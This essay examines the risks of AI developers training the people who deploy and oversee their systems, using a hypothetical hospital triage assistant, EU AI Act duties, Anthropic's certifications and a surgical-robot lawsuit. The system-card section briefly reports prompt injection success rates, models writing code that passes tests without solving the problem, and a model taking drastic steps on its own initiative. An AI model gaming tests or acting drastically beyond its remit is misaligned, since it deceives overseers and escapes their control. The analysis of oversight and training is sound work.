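# Risks when AI developers train the people who deploy and oversee their systems

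## Who teaches the people who run and check AI systems

People need training to use a complicated or hazardous product safely, and the company that sells the product often provides it. Makers of surgical robots train surgeons, and drug companies pay for courses that doctors take. AI developers (companies that build and sell AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) now write courses and exams for many of the people who install, run and check their systems. In maker-run training, the seller designs or delivers the teaching for users or overseers.

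Developers have good reason to train the people who deploy and oversee their systems, because they have the test results, failure reports and engineers. An outside teacher would have to get most of that from the developer anyway. But the developer also has a financial interest in the course. It gains when training is short, reassuring and quick to lead to a sale, and it may lose a customer if the training leaves people worried about the product. Evidence is needed to determine how much this interest damages safety training, which here means teaching people about a product's hazards, not fitting an AI model to data. The answer may well differ from one part of a course to another.

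### Five roles in one hospital

Suppose a hospital buys an AI triage assistant for its emergency department. All the figures about this hospital below are invented. The software reads a new patient's notes, pulse and blood pressure and proposes an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). A nurse accepts or changes the level.

The developer built the underlying language model and may never have heard of this hospital. The developer's staff need to know how the model fails, such as whether its answer changes when a nurse words the same symptoms differently, or whether its answers sound just as confident when half the readings are missing. They also have to explain these failures in a form that someone outside the company can use.

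The integrator is the consultancy that turned the model into a triage product and connected it to the hospital's records. Its engineers must work out which of the model's general weaknesses matter in an emergency department, what the software does when a blood pressure reading fails to arrive, and whether the developer's next update will change the urgency levels. To find out, they need to run the product on the hospital's past patients, whose outcomes are already on file.

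The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Its managers need to know how often the assistant ranks a seriously ill patient too low, how many patients an hour one nurse can properly check, and who is allowed to switch it off at night. They can leave the details of how language models work to others.

The triage nurse's job as overseer is to watch the assistant's output and correct or stop it. Older people sometimes have heart attacks without chest pain. If the assistant tends to send such patients to the waiting room, knowing this matters far more to the nurse than knowing how neural networks learn. The nurse also needs practice in resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, and assurance that nobody will complain about a slower queue.

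The last person is the auditor, who checks the system or the hospital and reports to someone else, such as a regulator or an insurer. An auditor who looks only at disagreements between nurse and software will miss the worst cases, where both were wrong. So the auditor has to know how to sample the agreements too, and how to test the seller's accuracy figures independently. An auditor who learned the product only from the seller's course may not think to do either.

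### Four decisions inside a course

Running a training course involves at least four tasks, which different people can do: choosing what the course covers, deciding how much of it a person must complete, setting the pass mark, and checking afterwards whether the trained people do the job well.

Sellers have the greatest advantage in knowledge, and the greatest temptation to favor their product, when they decide what a course covers. They can safely warn that "AI can make mistakes", but if they warn that the product ranks patients over 75 too low when they have no chest pain, a rival's sales team or an injured patient's lawyer would quote it. A course can be accurate in every sentence and still spend fifty minutes on features and five on failures. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the people who write a company's courses know the features well, believe in the product, and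 would find it odd to be asked for a lesson on when not to use it.

Buyers see immediately that longer training costs more. If a hospital has 200 triage nurses, an eight-hour course for each takes 1,600 paid hours away from patients, while a ninety-minute online course takes 300. A seller who says ninety minutes is enough has the cheaper product, and competitors will feel pressure to match it. A developer that sells certification, or uses it to tie consultancies to its products, may instead prefer a longer course, but the added hours won't necessarily cover hazards.

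An exam with a seemingly strict pass mark can still pass people who fail the important questions. If five of an exam's 20 questions concern the assistant's errors and the pass mark is 14, a nurse can get all five wrong and still pass with 15. If a third of the nurses failed, the hospital could not start using the system on the planned date and would complain to the seller. A seller who sets the standard therefore has a reason to keep it low enough that nearly everyone passes, or to allow unlimited resits.

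Checking the results could expose faults in the other three decisions, but the seller has little to gain from it. Completions and course ratings are easy to count and make good publicity. Missed heart attacks show up in the hospital's records months later and could have many causes. The seller may also want the training record so that it can shift blame away from its product after an accident, by using the certificate to argue that the nurse had learned about the risk and should have caught the error.

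A developer whose product injures patients loses customers and may face lawsuits, so it has reasons to teach well. This incentive is strongest when harm is quick, visible and easy to trace to the product. Any harm from a triage assistant would be spread over many hospitals and hard to tell from bad luck, while the developer benefits from the sale immediately. The developer's interest in sales also affects some of the four decisions more than others. A hospital could take the training content from the developer, set the hours itself, let a nursing body set the pass mark and have an outside auditor check the results. This would keep most of the developer's knowledge while removing much of its control.

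### Four levels of judging a course

Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, proposed in the late 1950s that an employer can judge a course at four levels. Satisfaction is whether the participants liked the course and thought it useful. Knowledge is whether they learned what it taught, which a test can measure. Behaviour is whether they work differently afterwards. Outcomes are the results the employer wanted, in this case fewer seriously ill patients left waiting.

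Imagine that the hospital's 200 nurses take the seller's ninety-minute course. They rate it 4.7 out of 5, their average test score rises from 55% to 90%, and nearly all can now define automation bias. A senior doctor reviews past cases in which the assistant ranked a patient too low. Nurses corrected 40 of every 100 such errors before the course and 41 after it, and seriously ill patients still wait just as long.

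The events in this story could happen even with an honest test. A written exam tests only whether a nurse with time to think can explain what automation bias is. The same nurse may still fail to notice, with eleven people in the queue, that a particular "4" should be a "2".

Behaviour is also easy to measure badly. If the hospital counts only how often nurses overrule the assistant, a course that makes them suspicious of every suggestion will look like a success. The reviewer has to count both the wrong suggestions that nurses accepted and the right ones that they rejected. Outcomes are even harder to measure, because missed emergencies are rare and a new doctor, a quiet winter or a software update could change the figures. The hospital would want a comparison, which it could perhaps get by training half of its shifts a few months before the rest.

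Whoever runs the course can easily collect satisfaction and test scores, but the measures that take more work require the deployer's records. A seller can therefore truthfully report excellent scores without knowing whether the course made anyone safer.

### What EU law requires as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main European law on these duties. It uses "deployer" in roughly the sense above. A "provider" is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the hospital example, the consultancy is the provider of the triage assistant if it sells the product under its own brand. The developer is the provider of the underlying model.

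The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment rewrote the general duty to teach staff and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for emergency patient triage. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A triage product that also counts as a medical device may fall under the later date.

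| Article | Who must act | What the article requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who work on their behalf | Since February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Risk management, including training for deployers "where appropriate" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
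| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Instructions for use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that people can effectively oversee | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Of these, only Article 4 binds the hospital today, and it is the weakest. It concerns AI literacy, which in the Act means the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wordings side by side. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". It now requires measures "to support the development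 of AI literacy", and a new sentence adds that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones.

The old rule was already a duty of effort because it included the words "to their best extent". *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the amendment, therefore overstates the change when it describes it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Before the amendment, the European Commission had also told companies that they did not have to measure what their employees knew or obtain a certificate, and that an internal record of training was enough. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, reproduces these answers in *Article 4*. The real loss is the word "sufficient".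 National authorities enforce the article, according to the Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*, and that word gave them a ground for calling a course inadequate.

The duties for high-risk systems are more demanding. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the system's tested accuracy, its limitations and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. That should make it harder for the consultancy to teach only that "AI can make mistakes". Article 14 comes close to a syllabus, because the provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Omnibus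 did not change the wording of these three articles, but it let the Commission limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, for some products where another safety law protects people equally well.

None of these articles sets a number of training hours or a pass mark. Under Article 26, the hospital must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. But it must also suspend the system and alert the authorities if it has reason to think that following those instructions creates a risk. A nurse who knows only what the provider has said about the product would struggle to notice such a risk.

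The developer's knowledge reaches the hospital indirectly, through the consultancy. If the consultancy converts a developer's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 requires the developer to tell the consultancy about "known limitations and failure modes". This is a useful addition, but the duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the consultancy only builds the developer's model into its own product, the two companies agree in writing what information the developer will provide.

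The law does not require training to be independent of the developer or of any other seller. Article 9 counts training by the provider among the ways to reduce risk. The Commission warned, in the answers that AESIA reproduces, that telling staff to read the instructions for use may well be insufficient and that Article 26 calls for more, but it did not say that the further training should come from somebody else. The Act bars the national authorities that approve product-testing bodies from having conflicts of interest with those bodies and from selling consultancy, but it has no such rule for the people who teach overseers. A hospital that relied entirely on the seller's course could meet Article 4 now. It could also meet Article 26 in December 2027 if its nurses were competent, though no article requires anyone to test whether they are.

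## What AI developers teach and certify

EU law lets a deployer rely on whatever teaching the seller provides, and AI developers now provide a lot of it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, aims its certification at integrators. In the hospital example, the certification would cover the consultancy's engineers, but not the hospital's managers, the triage nurse or the auditor.

### Anthropic's partner network and its exams

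Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network in March 2026 and promised to put $100 million into it that year. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, told CRN, a trade magazine for technology resellers, that the money pays for trial projects and a fund for investing in customers as well as training (*Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*). The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* reported that Anthropic also planned to employ five times as many people to work with partners, including engineers for live customer deals. CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push* reported that partners received the training materials from the start, together with the sales playbooks that Anthropic's own staff use.

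Anthropic's count of certified people rose from 10,000 in June to 36,000 in July. By late August, about 75,000 people at nearly 2,000 firms held 85,000 certifications, according to CRN's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*. Some 42,000 companies had registered with the network by then, so fewer than one in twenty had a certified employee. Ten large consultancies and IT firms have promised about 200,000 certifications between them, including 50,000 from Accenture and 30,000 from PwC, according to Anthropic's July announcement of three new credentials, *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work*.

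There are now four credentials, and Anthropic charges a modest fee for each exam:

| Credential | Intended for | Full price |
|---|---|---|
| Associate: Foundations | Anyone working on Claude projects, including non-technical staff | $99 |
| Developer: Foundations | Engineers who build applications with Claude | $125 |
| Architect: Foundations | People who design and build systems of AI agents | $125 |
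| Architect: Professional | Designers of large company-wide systems | $175 |

Pearson, an education company that also runs licensing exams for professions, has delivered the exams since 30 June 2026. Candidates prove their identity, then have two hours to answer multiple-choice questions under supervision and without notes. Some questions have several right answers. The pass mark is 720 on a scale from 100 to 1,000. Pearson adjusts the scale for the difficulty of each version, so 720 doesn't mean that a candidate got 72% right. Candidates who fail must wait 14 days before a second attempt, 30 before a third and 90 before a fourth, and can sit the same exam at most four times in twelve months. Corfield told CRN that the Architect: Foundations exam has a good pass rate but nowhere near 100%, without giving a figure.

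This test is much more serious than the quiz at the end of an ordinary online course. Pearson's software looks for signs of cheating, and Anthropic receives a list of suspected cheaters. Anthropic can then revoke certificates, and if it finds a pattern at one firm, it may act under that firm's partner agreement. A consultancy therefore can't simply declare its own staff competent.

Pearson makes cheating harder, but Anthropic still decides what candidates must know to pass. Its subject experts, including members of its Applied AI team, designed the exams. Engineers from the same team work alongside the biggest partners on customer projects. Anthropic also seems to set the pass mark, since an early FAQ for its first exam, *Claude Certified Architect*, already gave it as 720 when a different company was supervising. The courses have no required number of hours. An outside company therefore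 controls none of the four decisions in running a course, though it does make sure that the person who passed is the person named on the certificate.

The standard also drops after the first year. A certificate lasts twelve months, and the holder can renew it with a free online assessment. Anthropic's *Certification policies* describes this assessment as open-book, with unlimited retakes. An engineer who renews on time might never sit a supervised exam again, unless Anthropic changes the exam substantially and asks holders to pass the new version. This is a weak check when models change several times a year, but renewal does at least require people to review what has changed, which a lifetime certificate would not.

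Anthropic is inconsistent about what a certificate proves. Corfield told CRN that the company wanted its certifications to be recognised internationally as "the proof that somebody can deploy AI safely". When it announced the new credentials, Anthropic promised customers "validated capability, rather than course attendance". But its policies tell candidates that a certification "isn't a guarantee of your skills". The policies are closer to the truth, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how an engineer will apply their knowledge when a project is running late. A hospital choosing a consultancy will probably see the advertising but not the policies.

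### How certificates, sales and praise add up to a rank

Anthropic told candidates in an early FAQ that earning its certificate would not affect their firm's standing as a partner, and that separate certifications tied to the partner programme would come later. The same certificate now counts toward a firm's partner rank.

Anthropic ranks its partner firms as Registered, Select, Preferred or Global Premier. To reach Global Premier, the top rank, a firm needs 1,000 certified people, 100 customers across three regions and 15 public customer endorsements. Anthropic scheduled a review of every firm against these criteria for 1 October 2026, and promotions normally happen twice a year. Firms care about their rank because customers can look them up in a public directory. According to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Gives Claude Partners New Hub, Services Tiers*, the directory shows each firm's certification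 levels, working deployments and published customer references. Firms above the lowest rank get half off exam fees, and Global Premier partners paid nothing for exams until the end of August.

To see how the three requirements work together, suppose the consultancy that built the hospital's triage assistant has 1,000 certified engineers, 15 endorsements and 99 customers, and the hospital would be the hundredth. A month before the review, one of the engineers runs the assistant on old patient records, as the training recommends. The engineer finds that it ranks elderly patients without chest pain too low, and fixing this will take until December.

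If the consultancy tells the hospital to wait, it stays at 99 customers and misses the promotion, whereas going ahead with a warning in the manual brings it to 100. The engineer's certificate counts the same either way. The ranking doesn't count projects that a firm sensibly delayed or turned down, and a hospital that was talked out of a bad purchase is unlikely to publicly endorse Claude. Anyone at the consultancy who wants to do the right thing has to argue for it while the whole company is watching the customer count.

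Firms also have a more direct reason to sell, because Anthropic pays partners separately for bringing in new business, according to Channel Dive, another trade outlet. Channel Dive also reported that the partner portal updates each firm's revenue, contract value and commissions daily. The same portal tracks the firm's progress toward a higher rank.

This design is reasonable in some respects. A firm has to meet all three requirements, so it can't reach the top on sales alone, and without the first requirement it would have less reason to pay for training. A firm's customers are also some evidence of its skill. A firm that has finished a hundred projects has probably learned things that no exam covers, and a customer whose system failed badly won't endorse it. Corfield also said that Anthropic looks at the quality of deployments and at a "customer success score".

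These checks would catch a project that annoyed the customer, but they are much worse at catching slow harm to other people, such as the emergencies that the triage assistant missed. The hospital's managers might endorse that product because it had shortened the queue. Anthropic could easily fix part of this by giving firms credit for documented cases in which they advised a client against a deployment, or by removing the customer count from the ranking and rewarding sales only through commissions. Buyers could then treat a firm's rank as a measure of its competence.

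Anthropic is also under pressure to certify large numbers of people. A firm that has promised 20,000 certified staff needs most of them to pass, and Anthropic advertises the total. On a trip to Bengaluru planned about eight weeks ahead, it met its goal of certifying 5,000 people in person and had 29,000 more on the waiting list. None of this shows that the exam is too easy, but raising the pass mark would embarrass Anthropic's largest partners and lower the total it advertises, and no outside body has a say in the decision.

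### How much of the teaching concerns hazards

Anthropic tells candidates that each exam's guide is the authoritative list of what the exam covers. In the programme's first months, only partners could get the study guide for the Architect exam. This restriction fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that the credentials let a buyer know what a certified person was tested on. Anyone can read the descriptions of the preparation courses, which give a fair idea of the content.

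Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect* describes the course for the highest credential. Three of the course's seven learning objectives mainly concern safety. The first is to screen the model's inputs and outputs and authorise its actions so that the system "fails closed", meaning that it stops when a check breaks. The second is to write tests that any new model or design must pass before it goes live. The third is to send decisions to a suitable human reviewer, depending on how confident the system is, whether anyone can undo the decision and how serious a mistake would be. The other four objectives cover choosing a design, fitting it to a budget, persuading non-technical managers and getting a team to use the system.

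Anthropic's *Claude Certified Developer*, which describes the course for engineers, lists eight objectives. One is about testing, and another is about security, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Two more touch on hazards by including human approval for irreversible actions and limits on what Claude may do on a computer. So between a quarter and a half of each list is about things going wrong. This share is not an exact measure of teaching hours or exam marks, but it is far better than fifty minutes on features and five on failures, which one might fear from a seller. An engineer who met these objectives would test the triage assistant on past patients' cases before launch and make it pass unclear cases to a senior nurse.

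Neither list includes deciding that a client shouldn't use Claude. The description of the architects' course begins by assuming that the client will use it, saying that when an architect arrives, "the question is no longer whether Claude can do the task". Architects do choose which work to give Claude, so they could leave the dangerous parts to people. Another course in Anthropic's partner catalogue covers the "five decisions" of a company-wide rollout, which are structure and identity, access, governance, spending and visibility, and don't include whether to roll out at all.

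Readers can compare the courses with a developer's system card, its published safety report on a model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 is old but shows the kind of detail a developer has. In Anthropic's tests of the model operating a computer, it avoided prompt injection attacks 71% of the time by itself and 89% of the time with extra safeguards. The card also describes models writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and the model taking drastic steps on its own initiative after testers gave it wide powers and told it to act boldly.

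The courses name the first of these failures directly. They deal with the other two only through general precautions, such as tests, permissions and human approval. These are the right precautions, but an engineer needs to know what they are for. Somebody who has learned that tests define when the work is done, but not that a model may cheat on them, could trust a passing result too much. Figures matter too, because "Secure the system against prompt injection" sounds like a job that one can finish, but only 89% of attacks were blocked in Anthropic's own trial, so about one in nine got through. The lessons may well include such figures even if the one-line objectives do not. Anthropic could show what the lessons cover by publishing a table that matches each failure in its latest system card to the lesson that teaches it.

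Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which sells access to many developers' models, publishes the section weights for its professional exam for people who build with generative AI. "AI Safety, Security, and Governance" counts for 20% of the marks. The two largest sections, worth 31% and 26%, cover choosing and connecting models and building them into products. As with the nurses' exam in the hospital example, candidates only have to pass the exam as a whole, whatever they score on safety. Anthropic also sets a single overall pass mark and reports section results only as feedback. Either company could require a minimum score on its existing safety questions.

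### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has aimed its training at a much wider public. In September 2025 it announced that it would certify 10 million Americans by 2030, with the retailer Walmart among its first partners, and that it would build a jobs platform to connect employers with people who know how to use AI. It already ran the OpenAI Academy, which offered free lessons and events. In December 2025 it began trials of its first certification course, AI Foundations, which people take inside ChatGPT, and released a course for teachers on the education site Coursera.

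Teaching people inside ChatGPT lets them practise on the real product, where they can see it make mistakes. It also makes ChatGPT the tool they know best when an employer asks which one to buy. The commercial pressure differs from that on Anthropic's partners, because a shop worker with an OpenAI certificate doesn't get a higher rank for closing a sale, but OpenAI still gains a habitual user. The courses were also meant for everyday work, such as writing and summarising, so they would give a triage nurse little practice at catching one particular product's errors.

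Google's closest equivalent is its Generative AI Leader exam, launched in 2025 for managers and others without a technical background. In that year's exam guide, Google's own AI products made up about 35% of the marks, the basics of generative AI about 30%, and ways to improve a model's output about 20%. The remaining 15% went to business strategy, which included security and responsible use. Managers can learn useful things from such a course, but more than a third of what they pay to learn is Google's product range.

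Microsoft's entry-level exam, AI-900, gave responsible AI a more visible place. In the 2025 outline, it was one of two topics in a section worth 15–20% of the marks; the other was what AI can be used for. Candidates had to describe six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These are qualities a company would like its products to have, and teaching them carries no risk for Microsoft. But being able to list them doesn't help anyone notice when a particular product has gone wrong. A list of the product's known errors would have been more useful, though less comfortable for the company.

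Anthropic's two technical courses compare well with these, judging by their published outlines. They cover specific skills in testing and control, while the introductory exams test knowledge of principles and product names. This is partly because the technical courses serve engineers, and an introductory course for managers has less room for detail. But managers decide whether to buy a system and how many staff will watch it, so they need a lesson on when to say no at least as much as engineers do.

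### A teachers' union and its three funders

Outside the technology industry, the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, has used developers' money to set up its own courses. In July 2025 it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million from three companies. Microsoft was to give $12.5 million over five years and OpenAI $10 million, including $2 million in technical help and other resources. Anthropic put in $500,000 for the first year. The academy plans to train 400,000 teachers for free over five years.

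Critics objected that the companies were buying their way into classrooms. A teacher comfortable with one chatbot may bring it to 150 students a year, some of whom will keep using it as adults. On this view, $23 million is cheap marketing, at under $60 per teacher. Another concern is what the union will feel able to say. If evidence mounts that chatbots make pupils learn less, its academy would have to tell teachers to keep its own funders' products out of their lessons.

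Randi Weingarten, the union's president, answered that nobody else was offering to help. Teachers were already facing AI in their classrooms, and the union approached the companies first. She has also stressed that teachers lead the academy and design its courses.

The second part of this defence is stronger, because the union answers to members who will complain if the courses turn out to be sales demonstrations. Unlike Anthropic with its certification, the academy's funders don't choose what is taught. They still have influence, because a union that wants funding for a sixth year has a reason to please them. That influence would be easier to judge if the academy published its contracts and lesson plans, and taught teachers to compare the funders' products with competing ones and with using no AI.

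### The case for letting developers teach

The best argument for developer-run training is that developers have private knowledge of their models, and this knowledge keeps growing after release. Developers can learn about faults from customers in every industry, so a developer may hear about a strange failure at a bank months before the same failure occurs at a hospital. An independent teacher working from public documents would leave out much of this without knowing it. Anthropic also says that partners can take the same introductory training in applied AI that it gives its own employees. If so, the partners' engineers get an education close to an insider's.

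Developers can also update their courses quickly, which matters nearly as much. By November 2026 Anthropic's catalogue had courses on Claude Fable 5.1 and the Claude 5.5 models, all recent releases. A university or professional body could easily take a year to approve a syllabus, and by then students would be learning the weaknesses of a model no longer in use. In the course on the 5.5 models, Anthropic estimates that one of them costs 40% less to run than its predecessor on typical work, but says that the saving depends on the client. The course also gives partners the good advice to test the new models on the client's own tasks. A consultancy that did this for the triage assistant would find out whether the update had changed the urgency level assigned to any patient. The course then covers moving the client to the new model, as its title promises, but it is unclear what it tells partners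 to do if the old model performs better.

The third argument is cost. Anthropic's partner courses are free, and more than 400,000 people completed training there in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Corfield thinks companies will need millions of people who know how to put AI to use, and that "somebody has to build" this workforce. Governments and universities have not offered anything on that scale at that speed, and Weingarten's experience suggests that a union looking for money has few other sources of funding. At least this year, many people have no realistic alternative to a developer's course.

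These arguments are strong, but they don't justify everything the developers have taken on. Private knowledge and speed are reasons for developers to write the material or brief whoever writes it, and the need for money is a reason for them to pay for it. None of these reasons requires the developer to set the pass mark, restrict the exam guide to its partners or tie the results to sales, and none explains why a customer can't sit the exams. Anthropic promised in its first FAQ that the Architect certification would be open to the general public, but the current FAQ allows only employees of partner firms to register. If the hospital wanted one of its own engineers to have the same qualification as the consultants it was paying, in order to check their work, it would have to join Anthropic's partner network.

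Anthropic has published very little evidence on whether its training makes deployments safer. Its figures are counts of certified people, firms and completed courses, and promises of more. It has not published an exact pass rate, results from observing certified engineers at work, or a comparison of faults in systems built by certified and uncertified people. On Kirkpatrick's levels for evaluating training, its figures are at best evidence of knowledge. Publicity for the other programmes is also mostly about how many people they have reached or hope to reach.

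Comparing certified and uncertified engineers wouldn't show much about the effect of certification, because firms probably send their keenest people to the exam first. Anthropic missed an opportunity for a better test in Bengaluru, where tens of thousands of people wanted 5,000 places. It could have drawn the places by lot and promised the others a later date. After six months, outside engineers could have inspected a sample of the systems each group had worked on, without knowing who was certified, and counted how many had working safety checks, sensible human review and tests that a faulty model would fail. Anthropic could still do this at its next event, because it has long waiting lists and tens of thousands of people left to certify.

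## Surgical robot training and the Taylor lawsuit

Intuitive Surgical was teaching surgeons to use its da Vinci robot about a quarter of a century before Anthropic launched its exams. A surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, watches a three-dimensional picture of the inside of the patient's body and moves hand controls. The robot's arms repeat the movements with small instruments inserted through short cuts, but the robot makes no surgical decisions. Patients often recover faster than after open surgery, which needs a much longer cut. But even a surgeon who is excellent at open surgery has to learn to use the robot, and does some of that learning while operating on their first patients with it.

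Intuitive makes most of its money after the sale. Intuitive Surgical (2018) told investors that a da Vinci generally cost between $0.5 million and $2.5 million, and that each operation brought in $700 to $3,500 more for instruments and accessories, which wear out or expire. In 2017, instruments, servicing and leases produced 71% of its revenue. Intuitive therefore loses money when a robot stands idle because the hospital's surgeons are still in training, much as an AI developer that charges by use earns nothing from a customer while its staff are on a course. But the company also had a reason to train surgeons well, since it listed bad publicity about the "adequacy of training" among the risks to its business.

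### A course that shrank after the regulator had asked about it

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, let Intuitive sell the da Vinci for some operations in 2000 and for prostatectomy, the removal of the prostate gland, in 2001. The FDA "cleared" the robot rather than "approving" it. To get clearance, a manufacturer has to persuade the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. To get approval, it has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The FDA can then attach conditions to the sale, such as training for doctors.

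The FDA has no such power over a cleared device. *Salesmen in the surgical suite*, a March 2013 New York Times article by Rabin, quoted an FDA spokeswoman as saying that the agency "cannot require training programs as a condition of clearance". This is because the agency clears a device for sale if it is similar enough to an older one, and how long a surgeon needs to learn the new device is largely a separate matter.

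That suits a robot badly, though it may work well enough for a new model of scalpel. *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery*, a review of the research by Harris, Mohan and colleagues (2026), contrasts robotic surgery with keyhole surgery, which changed the way into the body but left the instruments in the surgeon's hands. A robot puts a digital interface between surgeon and patient, takes away much of the sense of touch and moves the surgeon away from the rest of the team. So a device can be similar enough to its predecessors to be cleared even though the person using it has a very different job.

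Before the FDA cleared the da Vinci, it twice asked Intuitive for more information on how the company would train doctors. Intuitive described a 70-item exam and three days of hands-on practice. By 2002, according to Rabin, it had replaced the exam with a ten-question online quiz and cut the practice at its own facility to one day. The FDA couldn't hold the company to the plan it had described.

The cut may not have made surgeons worse. Sixty of the 70 questions may have been trivial, and one well-run day can teach more than three slow ones. Rabin gives no results for surgeons who trained under either version. But a ten-question quiz has little room for hazards. Intuitive had at least three important warnings about prostate operations, on the patient's weight, previous surgery and position on the table, and covering each of them once would have taken three of the ten questions.

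### Fred Taylor's operation

Two Washington State courts have described what happened to Fred Taylor, a retired man from Bremerton, in opinions both titled *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*. Judge Melnick (2015) wrote for the Court of Appeals, and Justice Owens (2017) wrote for the Supreme Court. Both courts summarised evidence from a 2013 trial rather than hearing witnesses themselves, and their accounts differ on one important detail.

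Taylor's surgeon, Scott Bildsten, had performed between 80 and 100 open prostatectomies over 15 years. He was one of six doctors whom Intuitive trained for free, and his training included one day of hands-on practice in California. He watched more than ten da Vinci operations and then performed two proctored ones, supervised by an experienced surgeon. He testified that the two operations were "fairly long" but that he thought he had done "really well". Harrison Medical Center, which had bought the robot, then credentialed him to use the da Vinci without supervision.

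Taylor had prostate cancer and wanted it removed. Bildsten told him he was "just starting with the robotic technique", and Taylor agreed to begin with the robot and switch to open surgery if anything became unsafe. On 9 September 2008, Bildsten performed his first unsupervised da Vinci surgery on Taylor.

Intuitive had advised beginners against operating on patients like Taylor. It told them to choose people with a body mass index below 30, but Taylor weighed 280 pounds and had an index of 39. It told them to avoid anyone with earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and Taylor had undergone three such operations. It also told them to tilt the patient steeply, head down, so that they could see what they were doing. Taylor was too large for Bildsten to tilt him far enough, and his intestines kept sliding into view.

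After several hours Bildsten gave up on the robot and opened Taylor's abdomen. The two courts disagree about when he tore the wall of the rectum. According to Melnick, Bildsten tore it with his finger during the open part of the operation. According to Owens, he switched to open surgery after noticing the tear. In Melnick's account the robot did not directly cause the tear, but the hours Bildsten lost with it still harmed Taylor. Taylor spent about 15 hours in an operating room for what should have been a five-hour procedure, and the long anaesthetic led to muscle breakdown and kidney failure.

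He spent 20 days in intensive care and had a stroke there. Afterwards he was incontinent, had a colostomy bag and could not walk without help. He died in 2012 of heart disease that predated the operation. One doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death, which Intuitive disputed.

Testimony conflicts on whether Bildsten knew the warnings. Rabin reported before the trial that Bildsten had testified in a deposition that nobody told him a patient of Taylor's weight was a poor candidate. In Melnick's account of the trial, Bildsten understood that he should operate only on thin patients while he was new to the robot, and he admitted that Taylor was not a good choice. Joel Lilly, a urologist who testified for Intuitive, said the company's course taught surgeons to begin with "thin patients" who had no earlier abdominal surgery. Lilly also told the jury that Bildsten had been negligent.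 The Supreme Court took the same view of the evidence.

If the courts are right, the company's course contained the correct warnings and Bildsten had learned them. On Kirkpatrick's four levels, the training did well on satisfaction and knowledge but failed on behaviour. The 70-item exam would probably not have saved Taylor, because Bildsten could have correctly answered a question about heavy patients and still operated on one the following week. Bildsten needed someone with the authority to object when he chose this patient, such as a supervising surgeon or a hospital administrator with a rule about first cases.

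### Two supervised operations or two hundred

A learning curve describes how a person's results improve as they repeat a task. The trial produced two very different estimates of the da Vinci's learning curve, and the hospitals' requirements were far below both. The table gives these figures from the court opinions, along with Rabin's figure for a hospital in Billings, Montana.

| Who gave the number | Operations | What the number refers to |
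|---|---|---|
| Intuitive's minimum | 2 | Supervised operations before working alone |
| Harrison Medical Center | 2 | The same |
| Tacoma General Hospital | 3 | The same |
| Swedish Medical Center, Washington | 4 | The same |
| Hospital in Billings, 2009 | 5 | The same |
| Intuitive's estimate | 20–30 | Until a surgeon is comfortable with the robot |
| Other researchers, cited in expert testimony | 150–250 | Until a surgeon is comfortable and confident |

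Bildsten had done about 1% as many operations as the higher estimate, and at most a tenth as many as Intuitive's own figure. But the numbers measure different things. A surgeon can be safe with easy patients long before feeling confident with hard ones, and a hospital that required 150 supervised operations would train very few surgeons. Intuitive's advice was sensible in principle: surgeons should choose simple cases for their first four to six unsupervised operations and take on harder ones slowly.

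The learning curve matters more when a hospital decides, earlier on, whether a particular surgeon should start at all. Bildsten had done about six prostatectomies a year. At that rate, he would have needed three to six years to reach even Intuitive's estimate, and about 25 years to reach 150. He may have planned to operate more often or to use the robot for other procedures too, but a hospital that knew either estimate would have had good reason to ask about his plans.

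Training several surgeons at once makes this harder because they share one robot. Harris and colleagues give an example, based on one author's experience, in which about ten surgeons each do one operation a week on a single robot. At that pace, a surgeon needs about three years to do 150 operations. Each extra surgeon who takes the company's course gives the company another user, but slows the other surgeons' progress if the robot is already busy.

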